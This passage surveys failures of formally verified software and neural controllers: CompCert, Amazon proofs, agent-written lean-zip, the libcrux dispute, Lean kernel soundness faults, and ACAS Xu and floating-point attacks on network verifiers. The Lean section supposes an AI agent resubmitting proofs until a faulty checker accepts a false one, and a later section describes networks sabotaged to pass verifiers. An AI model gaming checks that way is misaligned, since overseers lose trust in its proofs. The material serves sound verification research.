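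In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined the unproved code and assumptions that CompCert's correctness theorem depends on, along with the repairs made over the years. None of the problems they list was in the proved parts. Most were in the last step, where unproved code takes a data structure describing the instructions, expands them and prints them as text. For some rarely used instructions, this code printed the values in the wrong order. In a modified version of CompCert, it printed "and" for "not-and". They regard these as ordinary engineering slips that systematic testing would catch. They add that researchers pay more attention to the translation from Coq into runnable code, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of no bug there that has made CompCert generate wrong code.

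An audit of CompCert also found specification errors that did no harm at the time. Some of CompCert's built-in operations overwrite registers (the processor's small storage slots), and the specification has to list which ones. On several processors the list was incomplete. This caused no failures because CompCert did not keep lasting data in the missing registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that does keep data there, proved it correct against the incomplete list, and released a compiler that generates wrong programs.

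Two proofs also do not combine automatically. The seL4 operating-system kernel has a proof about its C code, but compiling that code with CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof. Monniaux and Boulmé quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who explains that the two projects use different logics and that nobody can be certain they assume the same meaning for C. The same problem arises for any controller that is proved in C and compiled with CompCert.

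Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that CompCert has had "many orders of magnitude" fewer bugs than usual compilers. The Csmith totals alone, which include 202 bugs in the widely used compiler LLVM and 11 in CompCert, do not support so large a ratio. But Csmith's developers did not spend the same effort on every compiler, so the totals are a poor measure of either compiler. The location of the bugs is better evidence. CompCert remained exposed to bugs in its first and last steps and in its formal descriptions of C and of the processors.

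### Wrong proofs of correct code

Amazon publishes a library of basic C components, such as lists, text buffers and hash tables, that its security software builds on. It also publishes 169 proofs about them. Each is a short C function that states assumptions, calls a library function and asserts what must then be true. A checker explores every execution up to a chosen data size. For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year re-running these proofs with other tools, adapting all 169 to a second checker of the same type and 153 to a tool that uses a related method.

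Priya and colleagues report no new bugs in the library itself but several in its specifications, some more than two years old. One was in the definition of a valid text buffer. The definition should have required any buffer with a capacity above zero to have memory to write to, but it checked the length of the current text instead of the capacity. An empty buffer with capacity 10 and no memory therefore counted as valid. Every correct buffer also satisfies this weaker definition, so ordinary tests never failed. Priya and colleagues found the error when they allowed memory requests to fail, as can happen on a real computer. Their report led Amazon to review its other proofs of this kind, where it found many similar problems.

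A proof about a function that swaps two items in a queue was vacuous. Its author wanted to check that all the other items stay the same, but the condition for selecting them required a position to be both below one bound and above a higher one. No position could meet that condition, so the check never ran. Priya and colleagues found the mistake with a tool that tests whether every assertion is reachable. Amazon's coverage report, which shows the lines that a proof exercises, had listed the check as never reached, but nobody had acted on that for at least two years. Such reports are hard to use because lines can go unexercised for good reasons.

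The proof about multiplication shows that a repair can go wrong too. The library function multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the result is too large to store. The proof was supposed to confirm that errors occur only in that case, but it tested whether the *sum* was too large. The mistake went unnoticed because, to save computing time, the author had allowed the first number to be only zero or the largest possible value, and the two tests agree for those values. Amazon corrected the test. However, while the checker runs, the library replaces its own multiplication with the checker's, which the corrected test also uses. Priya and colleagues point out that the proof therefore no longer examines any code that the library actually runs.

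The same kind of replacement had hidden a fault in the library. One function tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros, and it can wrongly return false because it reads the memory in a way that the C language leaves undefined. The original checker was run only on a substitute. Priya and colleagues do not know whether the fault shows up in the software that Amazon ships. They list it as a specification bug, but it is a fault in the code.

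The auditors relied on manual inspection and a few chosen checks, and they write that they do not know what bugs remain. After verification, a second set of tools could find very little wrong in this library's code. The proofs gave less assurance than their number suggested, because some tested the wrong thing or nothing at all.

### A library that AI agents wrote and proved

By 2026, AI agents were producing programs together with their proofs. Ten agents working autonomously wrote lean-zip, a Lean library for compressing and decompressing files, along with its proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

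This theorem would also hold for two functions that copy their input unchanged, so it does not by itself require any compression. It also covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would supply other files. The agents' further proofs cover the individual steps of the compression method.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that included files the library had not made itself. Another AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not know about the proofs. Claude tested the code by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105.8 million runs, and also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against similar software.

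Claude found no memory fault, such as reading past the end of an array, in the proved code. Four inputs caused crashes, and the author traced two bugs. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which opens files that contain other files. The parser read a size from the file and requested that much memory without checking the size, so the program crashed when there was not enough. The usual unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual file. The agents had proved nothing about this parser. A refund agent would make the same mistake if it acted on a message claiming that a refund had been approved without checking the claim.

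The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every running Lean program uses. A calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow and give a number far too small, and the runtime then wrote past the end of the reserved block. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then. A monitor for AI agents that runs as compiled Lean code depends on this runtime, but Cedar does not, because the program that actually runs is written in Rust.

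Claude's large automated search for crashes and memory misuse found them only outside the proved code. Its tools would have missed incorrect output that caused neither, so the test provides little evidence that lean-zip decompresses correctly. The clean result for the proved code is also partly due to Lean's type system, which Claude credited in its own assessment. The type system rules out many memory faults in any program written in Lean, with or without a theorem about compression.

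The number of runs doesn't measure how often users' files would crash the program either, because a fuzzer deliberately tries strange files and keeps altering those that lead the program into new parts of its code.

### A dispute over what counts as verified

Cryspen maintains libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries that other software, including the messaging app Signal, has used. The company describes parts of libcrux as formally verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, reports 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

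The faults with practical consequences were in the unverified code. One part mishandled byte order on some processors, which caused real messages in Signal to fail to decrypt. In hpke-rs, a counter could return to zero after a very large number of messages, and the library would then reuse a value that must never repeat. Two more faults violated the American standard for a new type of digital signature. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's auditing firm, describes one as a security check that never took effect and the other as a mistake in decoding part of a signature from bytes. Cryspen repaired both in March 2026 and credited the discoverer.

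Cryspen had replied to the first findings in February. Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of libcrux is verified, that the company documents which parts are, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Bhargavan took responsibility for the byte-order fault, which was in a fallback routine that the test machines never ran.

Bhargavan also described HACL\*, an older library with a longer record. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source and added some 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years they corrected the specifications twice, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C. This is a developer's recollection, not an audit, but it is consistent with the findings on CompCert and the distributed systems.

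Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors in specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, an encryption standard, in response to the claim that the verified code had no known bugs. The simplest was in the rounding of a division. A program can round to the nearest whole number by adding half of the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder. The specification has two similar formulas with different divisors, but it used half of the first divisor in both. For one input, the second formula gives 312 where the standard requires 208. Another error was a formula that added two quantities written in incompatible forms. The third was a false supporting statement, used in a proof, that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single binary digit.

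The running code was correct in all three places. An attempt at a complete proof would have exposed the errors by failing, because correct code cannot satisfy a wrong formula. But the proofs never ran because, by default, Cryspen's build process accepted the relevant files without checking them. The project's status table still listed the file containing the false statement about binary digits as verified for correctness.

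The two sides use "verified code" differently. Bhargavan's claim holds for code whose proof a computer has checked, because none of the three errors is a fault in such code, but not for everything that the status table listed as verified. Bhargavan also wrote that all code must be verified again before any change is accepted. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated process that turned on the skipped proofs. The two statements conflict for the files with skipped proofs, and anyone can check Symbolic Software's finding because the repository is public.

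Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Bhargavan is Cryspen's chief research scientist and, according to Symbolic Software, wrote the specification with the two wrong formulas. Symbolic Software sells audits and later published a library that competes with hpke-rs. Symbolic Software's tone is hostile, but its claims about the code are specific, and Cryspen adopted several of its repairs.

Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects managed these failures differently, in whether they documented the limits of each proof and whether they ran the proofs automatically on every change. A user of a "verified" controller can ask its supplier about both practices without understanding the proof.

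### Faults in the proof checker

All of these results assume that the proof checker is correct. In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final check of every proof. A soundness fault lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, from which any other statement can be proved. Lean's developers repaired two such faults within a week in July 2026.

*Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) records the first repair, on 22 July. Patrick Hulin had found the fault with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and such a program could already get a bad proof accepted by cruder means. The fault did not affect the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

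Six days later they repaired a more serious fault, which Ramana Kumar had discovered. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), it could also defeat the recommended procedure. An independently written checker did not have this fault, but it had contained a different one until shortly before, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Two independent checkers protect well against accidents, since an honest mistake is unlikely to fit two unrelated faults, but less well against someone who searches for a proof that gets past both.

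Coq has a similar history, averaging one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé are not worried about this for CompCert. They reason that a Coq bug would do damage only if CompCert's developers triggered it by accident, in code that looked innocent enough to pass inspection, and if the resulting compiler errors were too rare for tests to catch.

Their argument assumes that people writing proofs want them to be right. It is less reassuring when an AI agent submits one attempt after another until the checker accepts one, because this process can select false proofs that the checker accepts. Lean's release notes do not describe an AI agent getting a false proof accepted this way, but Hulin's discovery shows that a current model can help find the faults an agent would need to do so.

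A fault can also arise outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a valid proof of a theorem whose genuine Lean proof runs to 13 million lines. The lines exploited a function for cutting up text. Its compiled version returned a different result from its mathematical definition. This flaw affects only proofs that use compiled code to settle a step, and Lean lists that reliance among a proof's assumptions if the user asks for them.

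Faults in a proof checker are easier to recover from than other errors in the trusted base, because once the developers have repaired the checker, anyone can run the old proofs through it again. A policy proved in early 2026 therefore needs a second check, but not a new proof if the old one passes.

### From servers to controllers

A proof should protect a braking rule or refund rule as well as it protects a protocol, because a structured state is as exact as a server's internal data. But much more remains outside the proof when a controller uses a camera, so verification covers only a small part of a self-driving car's code, compared with most of a server's. In the distributed systems, the code connecting the proved part to the rest was a few hundred lines that a person could read and test. A vision network that supplied the input for Prebet and colleagues' small highway network would have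 to be far larger than the network they verified, and nobody could audit it by reading it.

Developers of ordinary software can also extend a proof to cover more of the program, as CompCert's developers did after the Csmith tests. CompCert has a formally verified parser, which is possible because C has a written grammar to prove the parser against. No such definition exists for images that show a lorry, so a developer has no specification against which to prove a vision network correct.

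Counting bugs makes less sense for a vision network than for ordinary software. A server that crashes on certain bytes does so every time until somebody repairs the code. A vision network misses lorries in some share of images, and retraining it may correct some of these errors and introduce others. The useful measure is how often the network errs in the conditions where the car drives. None of these audits measured such a rate, even for ordinary software. In Verdi, a request could be half-read on any busy day, while memory ran out only if a server fell hundreds of thousands of requests behind, yet each counts as one bug.

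Finally, 9 of the 11 bugs at the interface between proved and unproved code made a server crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's proofs did not rule this out because they cover the answers a server gives but do not guarantee that it will answer. A crash may be tolerable in a refund monitor if no refund can go out until the monitor has approved it, but it is not tolerable in the car. The theorem about the crude car assumes that the controller runs at least every T seconds. When the program hangs, that assumption is false and the car continues at its last chosen speed.

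## Simulation tests of neural controllers against their specifications

A simulator can give a neural controller the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so the input premise holds automatically. Any remaining failure comes from one of the other three premises that connect a theorem to a real system, which concern the requirement, the environment model and the code that runs the network. Researchers have tested small networks for cars and aircraft this way, comparing their behaviour with what a proof requires.

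### A proved envelope for a highway car

Prebet and colleagues based their highway study on a published case study that included a written description of the car, a simulator called highway-env and scripts for training a network. They first proved that any controller is safe if it stays within a control envelope, a rule that permits any acceleration that leaves the car able to stop in time and otherwise requires braking.

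The envelope compares stopping points. Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s and can always brake at 5 m/s² or more, so it needs at most 90 m to stop. The car in front travels at 25 m/s and might brake at up to 10 m/s², which stops it within 31.25 m. The gap between the cars must then be more than 90 − 31.25 = 58.75 m, and even that is enough only if the car behind brakes immediately. If its controller may have to wait a full second for its next turn, the other actions need more room:

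| Action now | Distance covered before the next turn | Distance to stop after that | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | none | 90 m | 58.75 m |
| Idle | 30 m | 90 m | 88.75 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 32.5 m | 122.5 m | 123.75 m |

Prebet and colleagues proved this with symbols in place of the numbers. Their proof depends on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The invariant is that the car could still avoid a crash by braking now.

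They then derived the condition that, in every state satisfying the invariant, the network's highest-scoring action must be one the envelope permits. In the example, when the gap is more than 58.75 m, the network may choose "idle" only if the gap also exceeds 88.75 m, and "accelerate" only if it exceeds 123.75 m. This condition concerns a single decision, so a verifier can check it without simulating any motion. It still protects the whole trip, because each permitted action leads to a state in which the invariant holds again. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves in general that if a sound verifier finds no state within the invariant where the network breaks the condition, the envelope's safety theorem applies to the network for an unlimited time.

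Prebet and colleagues simplified the condition for their verifier, NCubeV, by assuming that the software around the network translates its choices correctly, so that "brake" always slows the car and "idle" leaves its speed unchanged. The simulator's default setting violated this assumption. "Brake" only lowered a target speed, so it could make the car speed up if the new target was still above its current speed. Prebet and colleagues point out that "faster" could likewise slow the car if the raised target was still below its current speed. They found the mismatch by inspecting the simulator by hand. The prover could not have found it, because it worked only from the written description.

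### Networks that passed their tests

A network with two layers of 256 neurons, trained after the setting was corrected, never crashed in 1,000 runs in the simulator's ordinary traffic. NCubeV then searched for 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions of states in which the network breaks the condition. Starting the simulator from one point in each region produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the same starting points produced 3,593 crashes.

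The team also tested the network from 1,000 random starts behind a car that braked hard, with the network's car limited to its minimum braking power. All the starts satisfied the invariant, so braking in time would always have prevented a crash. The network crashed in 996 of the 1,000 runs. It never crashed with either the monitor described earlier or the shield.

In ordinary traffic, the simulator's average reward, its score for driving well, fell from 17.63 to 16.72 with the monitor but stayed at 17.63 with the shield. The monitor in these runs was a Python version without the proof that the VeriPhy tool provides for compiled code. The rule it applied was proved, but the zero crashes are a test result for that program.

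Prebet and colleagues trace the network's weakness to its training. The other cars in the simulator follow a model designed to study traffic jams, and they rarely brake hard. The simulator also always gives the network's car full braking power, although the written description allows for less, and it seems to start its runs from only a small part of the permitted states. A network trained there learns little about emergencies, and testing it in the same simulator does not reveal this weakness.

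For the second network, the team started 80% of training runs in states where braking could still prevent a crash. In each control round, a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. The team also simplified the task by fixing the braking power at 5 m/s². This training produced the small network described earlier, which passed its 1,000 test runs but had 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Points from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic, in addition to the 8,713 behind a braking car.

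These counts are not crash rates. The number of regions depends on how the network divides up the state space, and a region can be tiny. The starting points also came from places where the verifier had already found a fault. Teuber and colleagues also studied a network that steers an airship in wind. It performed very well on average in tests, but their verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

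### Was the model wrong, or the simulator?

In 181 of the crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of those behind a braking car, the car would have crashed even if it had braked fully from the start, which the theorem rules out.

The cause was the simulator's time step. The theorem assumes continuous motion, while highway-env moves the cars in small jumps. Suppose a simulator makes ten jumps a second and in each one moves the car at the speed it had when the jump began. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s then travels 91.5 m before it stops, instead of 90 m. A car braking equally hard from 25 m/s travels 1.25 m too far. If the faster car is following the slower one, the gap between them ends up 25 cm too small, which is enough for a crash if the faster car should have stopped just short. With 100 jumps a second, the false crash in the team's example disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused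 by the network remained.

Prebet and colleagues ask whether they were right to blame the simulator throughout. They changed its settings to fit the theorem, but could instead have built a different model for the car in the simulator. They justify their choice by citing the written description, but note that such a document may not always exist.

Whether the theorem or the simulator is the better guide seems to depend on the mismatch. The theorem is clearly better on the time step, because real cars do not move in jumps. The simulator's traffic model is a reasonable picture of an ordinary day, but it leaves out the rare events that a safety theorem has to cover. Neither document settles what "brake" means, so somebody has to examine the real car. If its control system accepts target speeds, as the simulator's does, the theorem models the car incorrectly.

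The mismatch also affected the shield, which is supposed to apply its check only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that testing for this condition would have switched the shield off in most states. The team relaxed the test to check only whether the state satisfied the invariant. They also had to widen its speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. The relaxed shield prevented every crash in their runs, but it no longer checked that the cars moved as the theorem assumes.

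### One decision and a whole encounter

The highway condition covers a whole trip because the team derived it from an invariant. Other true statements about single decisions may prove much less. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn left or right.

ACAS Xu's designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw output of this method at hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the table in about a thousandth of the space. The networks take in the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft and choose no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

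These networks became a standard test for verifiers. The original researchers wrote ten properties, each about a single decision. One requires a network to command a turn if the other aircraft, the intruder, is directly ahead and approaching. Checking a property originally took seconds to days, and some checks never finished. The rules in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed about two minutes for each of 186 checks.

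A network can satisfy the property about an approaching intruder and still cause a collision, for example by commanding the turn too late or reversing it a few seconds afterwards. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed whole encounters, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course and so the network's next input. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system.

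Bak and Tran's method works backwards from collisions, which they define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. It divides these situations into small cells. For each cell, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each kind of advice, and runs the networks to check whether they would have produced that advice there. The search repeats this step until no earlier state remains or until it reaches a permitted starting state, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart. To keep the number of cases finite, the method rounds the state to a grid before it enters a network. When the search finds a collision in this rounded system, Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks.

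Finding a collision usually took less than a minute, and replaying the encounters with the original networks also produced collisions. In one encounter, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft they control is too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into the path. A third collision is probably caused by how the input represents the intruder's direction. A few seconds before the collision, the direction passes from −180° to +180°, which are the same direction but very different numbers, and the advice changes from weak left to strong right.

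Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system never collides in part of the operating range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original networks, and Bak and Tran found a collision with those networks at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

Random simulation would have found the slow-aircraft collisions but probably not this one. Bak and Tran's simulations averaged about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft were at equal altitude, but only 0.07 when they began at different altitudes and converged. In 150 million such runs, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 343 feet per second.

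The original evaluation also used 1.5 million simulated encounters, with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres. Evaluations of this kind compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran note that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. People on board would presumably also want a system that never steers a safe aircraft into a collision, which this measure does not test.

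### What researchers have proved about collision avoidance

Proofs about whole encounters exist for simpler versions of the system. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that networks inspired by ACAS X can be safe if the aircraft's movements stay within stated bounds. Loosening the bounds could make encounters unsafe. Bak and Tran report that the horizontal part of this analysis fixed both aircraft's speeds and took 227 hours of processor time. Their method, applied to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds, proved the rounded system safe in about a minute.

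Many tools that check whole runs calculate every state the system could reach within a fixed time, often only seconds. Teuber and colleagues avoided this time limit for a vertical version of the collision avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend. They derived a condition on single decisions from an invariant in an earlier proof about collision avoidance, then checked eight networks against it, each of which handles a different previous piece of advice.

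With an intruder in level flight, two of the eight networks were safe for an unlimited time: the ones used after the advice "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one case, the advice switched from a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute to an equally fast descent, and the aircraft came too close six seconds later. The two safety results do not cover the advice "clear of conflict", and when the team allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

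The networks, with 270 neurons each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024. Their verifier has to cover every input to the network, while tools that handle much larger networks typically check only a tiny neighbourhood around each chosen input.

Christensen and colleagues use a different method that does not require the network to be right everywhere. They run the network on every entry of the original table and, wherever it is wrong, store the correct advice in a small table of exceptions. At runtime, the program checks the exceptions first and otherwise uses the network. In the best designs, which had three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons, the network was right for at least 97% of the entries. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice.

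This guarantees that the combined system agrees with the table at every point of its grid. The table is the specification, so the system reproduces any dangerous advice the table contains. Teuber and colleagues report that earlier researchers had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe, so such advice is a real possibility. Checking every grid point also doesn't by itself prove anything about the points in between, where real aircraft also fly. Christensen and colleagues also worked with simplified systems. In the horizontal one, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and the full operational tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

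### Proofs with real numbers, networks with rounded ones

A correct proof about a network may not apply to the network that runs. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and need rounding after every step. The usual 32-bit format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) and rounds it to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

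A neuron adds up many products, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On some systems the order varies from run to run. The computed score can therefore differ slightly from the score in the proof.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit such differences. They took ordinary image classifiers and a verifier that reported when no small change to an image could alter the classifier's answer. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just give that assurance, then searched for a tiny change that altered the answer anyway. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases across five ways of running the networks.

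Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and altered the networks. They distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, while a practically sound one bounds every output the network can produce on the computer where it runs. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

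The proof by Szász and colleagues needs only a sum of three numbers, 1, 1 and ω, where ω is 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. A careful verifier keeps a lower and an upper bound on each result and rounds them outwards. If it calculates (1 + 1) + ω, no rounding occurs, and both bounds are ω + 2. A computer that starts with ω instead loses each 1 to rounding and gets ω, which is outside the bounds. The verifier's bounds account for rounding correctly, but only in its own order of addition. Trying an obvious alternative order, such as largest number first, does not solve the problem in general, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable.

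They then built this kind of sum into a network that recognises handwritten digits. An added neuron calculates a sum whose result depends on the computer, and one of the possible results makes the rest of the network give wrong answers. The fault does not require a special image. One of the altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and another did the reverse. The accuracy of a third depended on the order of addition. On a graphics processor with the widely used PyTorch library, it scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

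Szász and colleagues tested ten set-ups of well-known verifiers on these networks:

| Fault depends on | Verifier set-ups that missed it | Did the fault occur in use? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 | Yes, in one of eight environments |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 | No, in none of eight environments |

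They attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck, since none of the methods guarantees that it covers every order.

One objection to the hardest test is that the fault never occurred in any of the eight environments, so a verifier that approved the network was right about all of them. Szász and colleagues reply that it is very difficult to list every order of calculation a complex computer might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. The precision test does not have this weakness. Nine of the ten set-ups calculated in 64 bits, while mainstream machine-learning libraries typically use 32, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

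All these networks were sabotaged, so the results do not show how often rounding invalidates the proof of an ordinary network. For a highway network trained in good faith, rounding would usually shift the point where it switches from "idle" to "brake" only slightly, and a small safety margin would absorb the shift. The attack matters most when a buyer relies on a verifier to vet someone else's network, because the network could pass and then accelerate towards a lorry on the buyer's hardware. Jia and Rinard reject margins as a general remedy because an attacker can design a network that magnifies rounding errors.

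### Bringing the arithmetic into the proof

One solution is to verify the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* treats the network's code as ordinary software, including every rounding step. This requires the code itself, because common file formats for exchanging networks omit the necessary details. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates that rely on a bound on how fast a network's output can change with its input.

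Szász and colleagues describe a case in which existing methods would work, though they do not offer a practically sound verifier. If the computer always adds in the same known order, a verifier that uses this order and the same rounding rules gives correct bounds. The proof holds only for that environment, and a new processor, library version or batch size could invalidate it. An engineer relying on such a proof in a car therefore has to control the car's software and hardware as strictly as the network's weights.

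Jia and Rinard suggest removing the rounding errors instead. If every weight and every value inside the network is a multiple of 1/16, then every product is a multiple of 1/256, and so is every sum of products. As long as the accumulated error is always less than 1/512, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 restores the exact result, whatever the order of addition. The network that runs then matches the network in the proof. However, such coarse networks are harder to obtain, because researchers know less about training them to be robust.

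Bak and Tran avoid much of the problem by running the networks on a finite list of inputs instead of reasoning about their arithmetic. Christensen and colleagues also check their networks by running them. The results apply to an aircraft only if its computer gives the same advice for every input on the list. An engineer can test this by repeating the runs on the aircraft's computer, provided that its calculations do not vary from run to run.

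A monitor checks the action the network actually chose, so the network's rounding doesn't affect safety. Only the monitor's arithmetic matters, and for the highway car that is a short formula about speeds and stopping distances rather than the network's thousands of additions.

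## Experiments with cameras and sensors feeding a proved controller

Outside a simulator, a controller has to get its structured state from sensors, so the input premise no longer holds automatically.

### Why images resist proof

CompCert's developers could verify a parser because C has a written grammar, but there is no formal definition of what an image shows. Even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 brightness values, and no known formula separates the lists that show a pedestrian from those that show a postbox. People can label example images, but comparing a network's outputs with those labels only tests the network and does not prove it correct.

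*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) states some weaker requirements exactly, in a logic for perception systems. One requires the box a detector draws around each detected car to overlap itself by at least 10% of its area across three frames, which catches boxes that jump about. But a detector that never reports a car also satisfies this requirement, because it draws no boxes to check.

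Verifiers can also prove that a network's output for a given image stays the same when every pixel changes by a tiny amount, but real changes are rarely of this kind. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* points out that a slight turn of the camera could change every pixel, and that a limit on pixel changes wide enough to allow for this would be too loose to be useful.

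Researchers therefore replace the part they cannot specify with something a proof can handle. They use a limit on the size of the reading errors, a table of measured error rates, or an artificial camera. Each substitute adds an assumption. In most of the experiments, either an aircraft has to follow the centreline while taxiing or a car has to brake for an obstacle.

### Proving safety for every error within a limit

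The method by Lin and colleagues, described earlier, treats each reading as the true state plus an error of limited size. They applied it to an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A short formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 10 m from the centreline within 20 seconds.

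Lin and colleagues recorded the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator to choose the limits. They then calculated whether any sequence of errors within given limits could push the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft was provably safe with limits wide enough to cover 99.68% of the recorded errors. It was not provably safe with limits that covered 99.7%, but changing the two constants in the steering formula made it safe again.

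The calculation also produces the error sequences that cause failures. If the formula reacts strongly to the estimated position, the aircraft over-corrects when the network misjudges that position. If the formula reacts strongly to the estimated angle, the aircraft can drift off the runway while the readings show it aligned with the centreline.

This kind of proof covers the worst possible error at every moment, so it holds even when successive errors are not independent, as when ten images err in the same direction. Random simulation handles such sequences badly, because random errors tend to cancel out instead of adding up. Lin and colleagues also studied a rover that steers around obstacles, and simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. The simulations missed many of the starting states that the calculation had shown to be unsafe. More runs would hardly have helped,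 because the estimates had already settled after 1,000.

The added assumption is that every error stays within the limits. Limits that cover 99.68% of errors leave out about one image in 310. If the aircraft takes ten images a second and the errors are independent, about 47% of 20-second runs contain at least one image with an error outside the limits. One such image will not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the theorem does not apply to that run. The 99.68% was measured on one set of test images. The share could be lower in rain or at night, and the proof does not establish how much lower.

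Engineers can sometimes account for changing conditions in the limits. The rover, based on a NASA concept for driving through the lunar night, loses track of its position in the dark. Lin and colleagues let the position error grow by 0.1 m for every second the headlights are off. They then calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and derived a rule that switches on the lights only when necessary. The guarantee holds only if darkness affects the readings as the model describes. Such limits cannot usefully cover an unfamiliar object that the network fails to report, like the missed lorry described earlier.

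### Measuring error rates and calculating the chance of failure

Other researchers replace the camera and the vision network with a table of how often the network errs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answer. The results for heading were:

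| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws a reading at random from the row for the true state, the controller picks an action for that reading, and the aircraft moves to a new band. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the sequences in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

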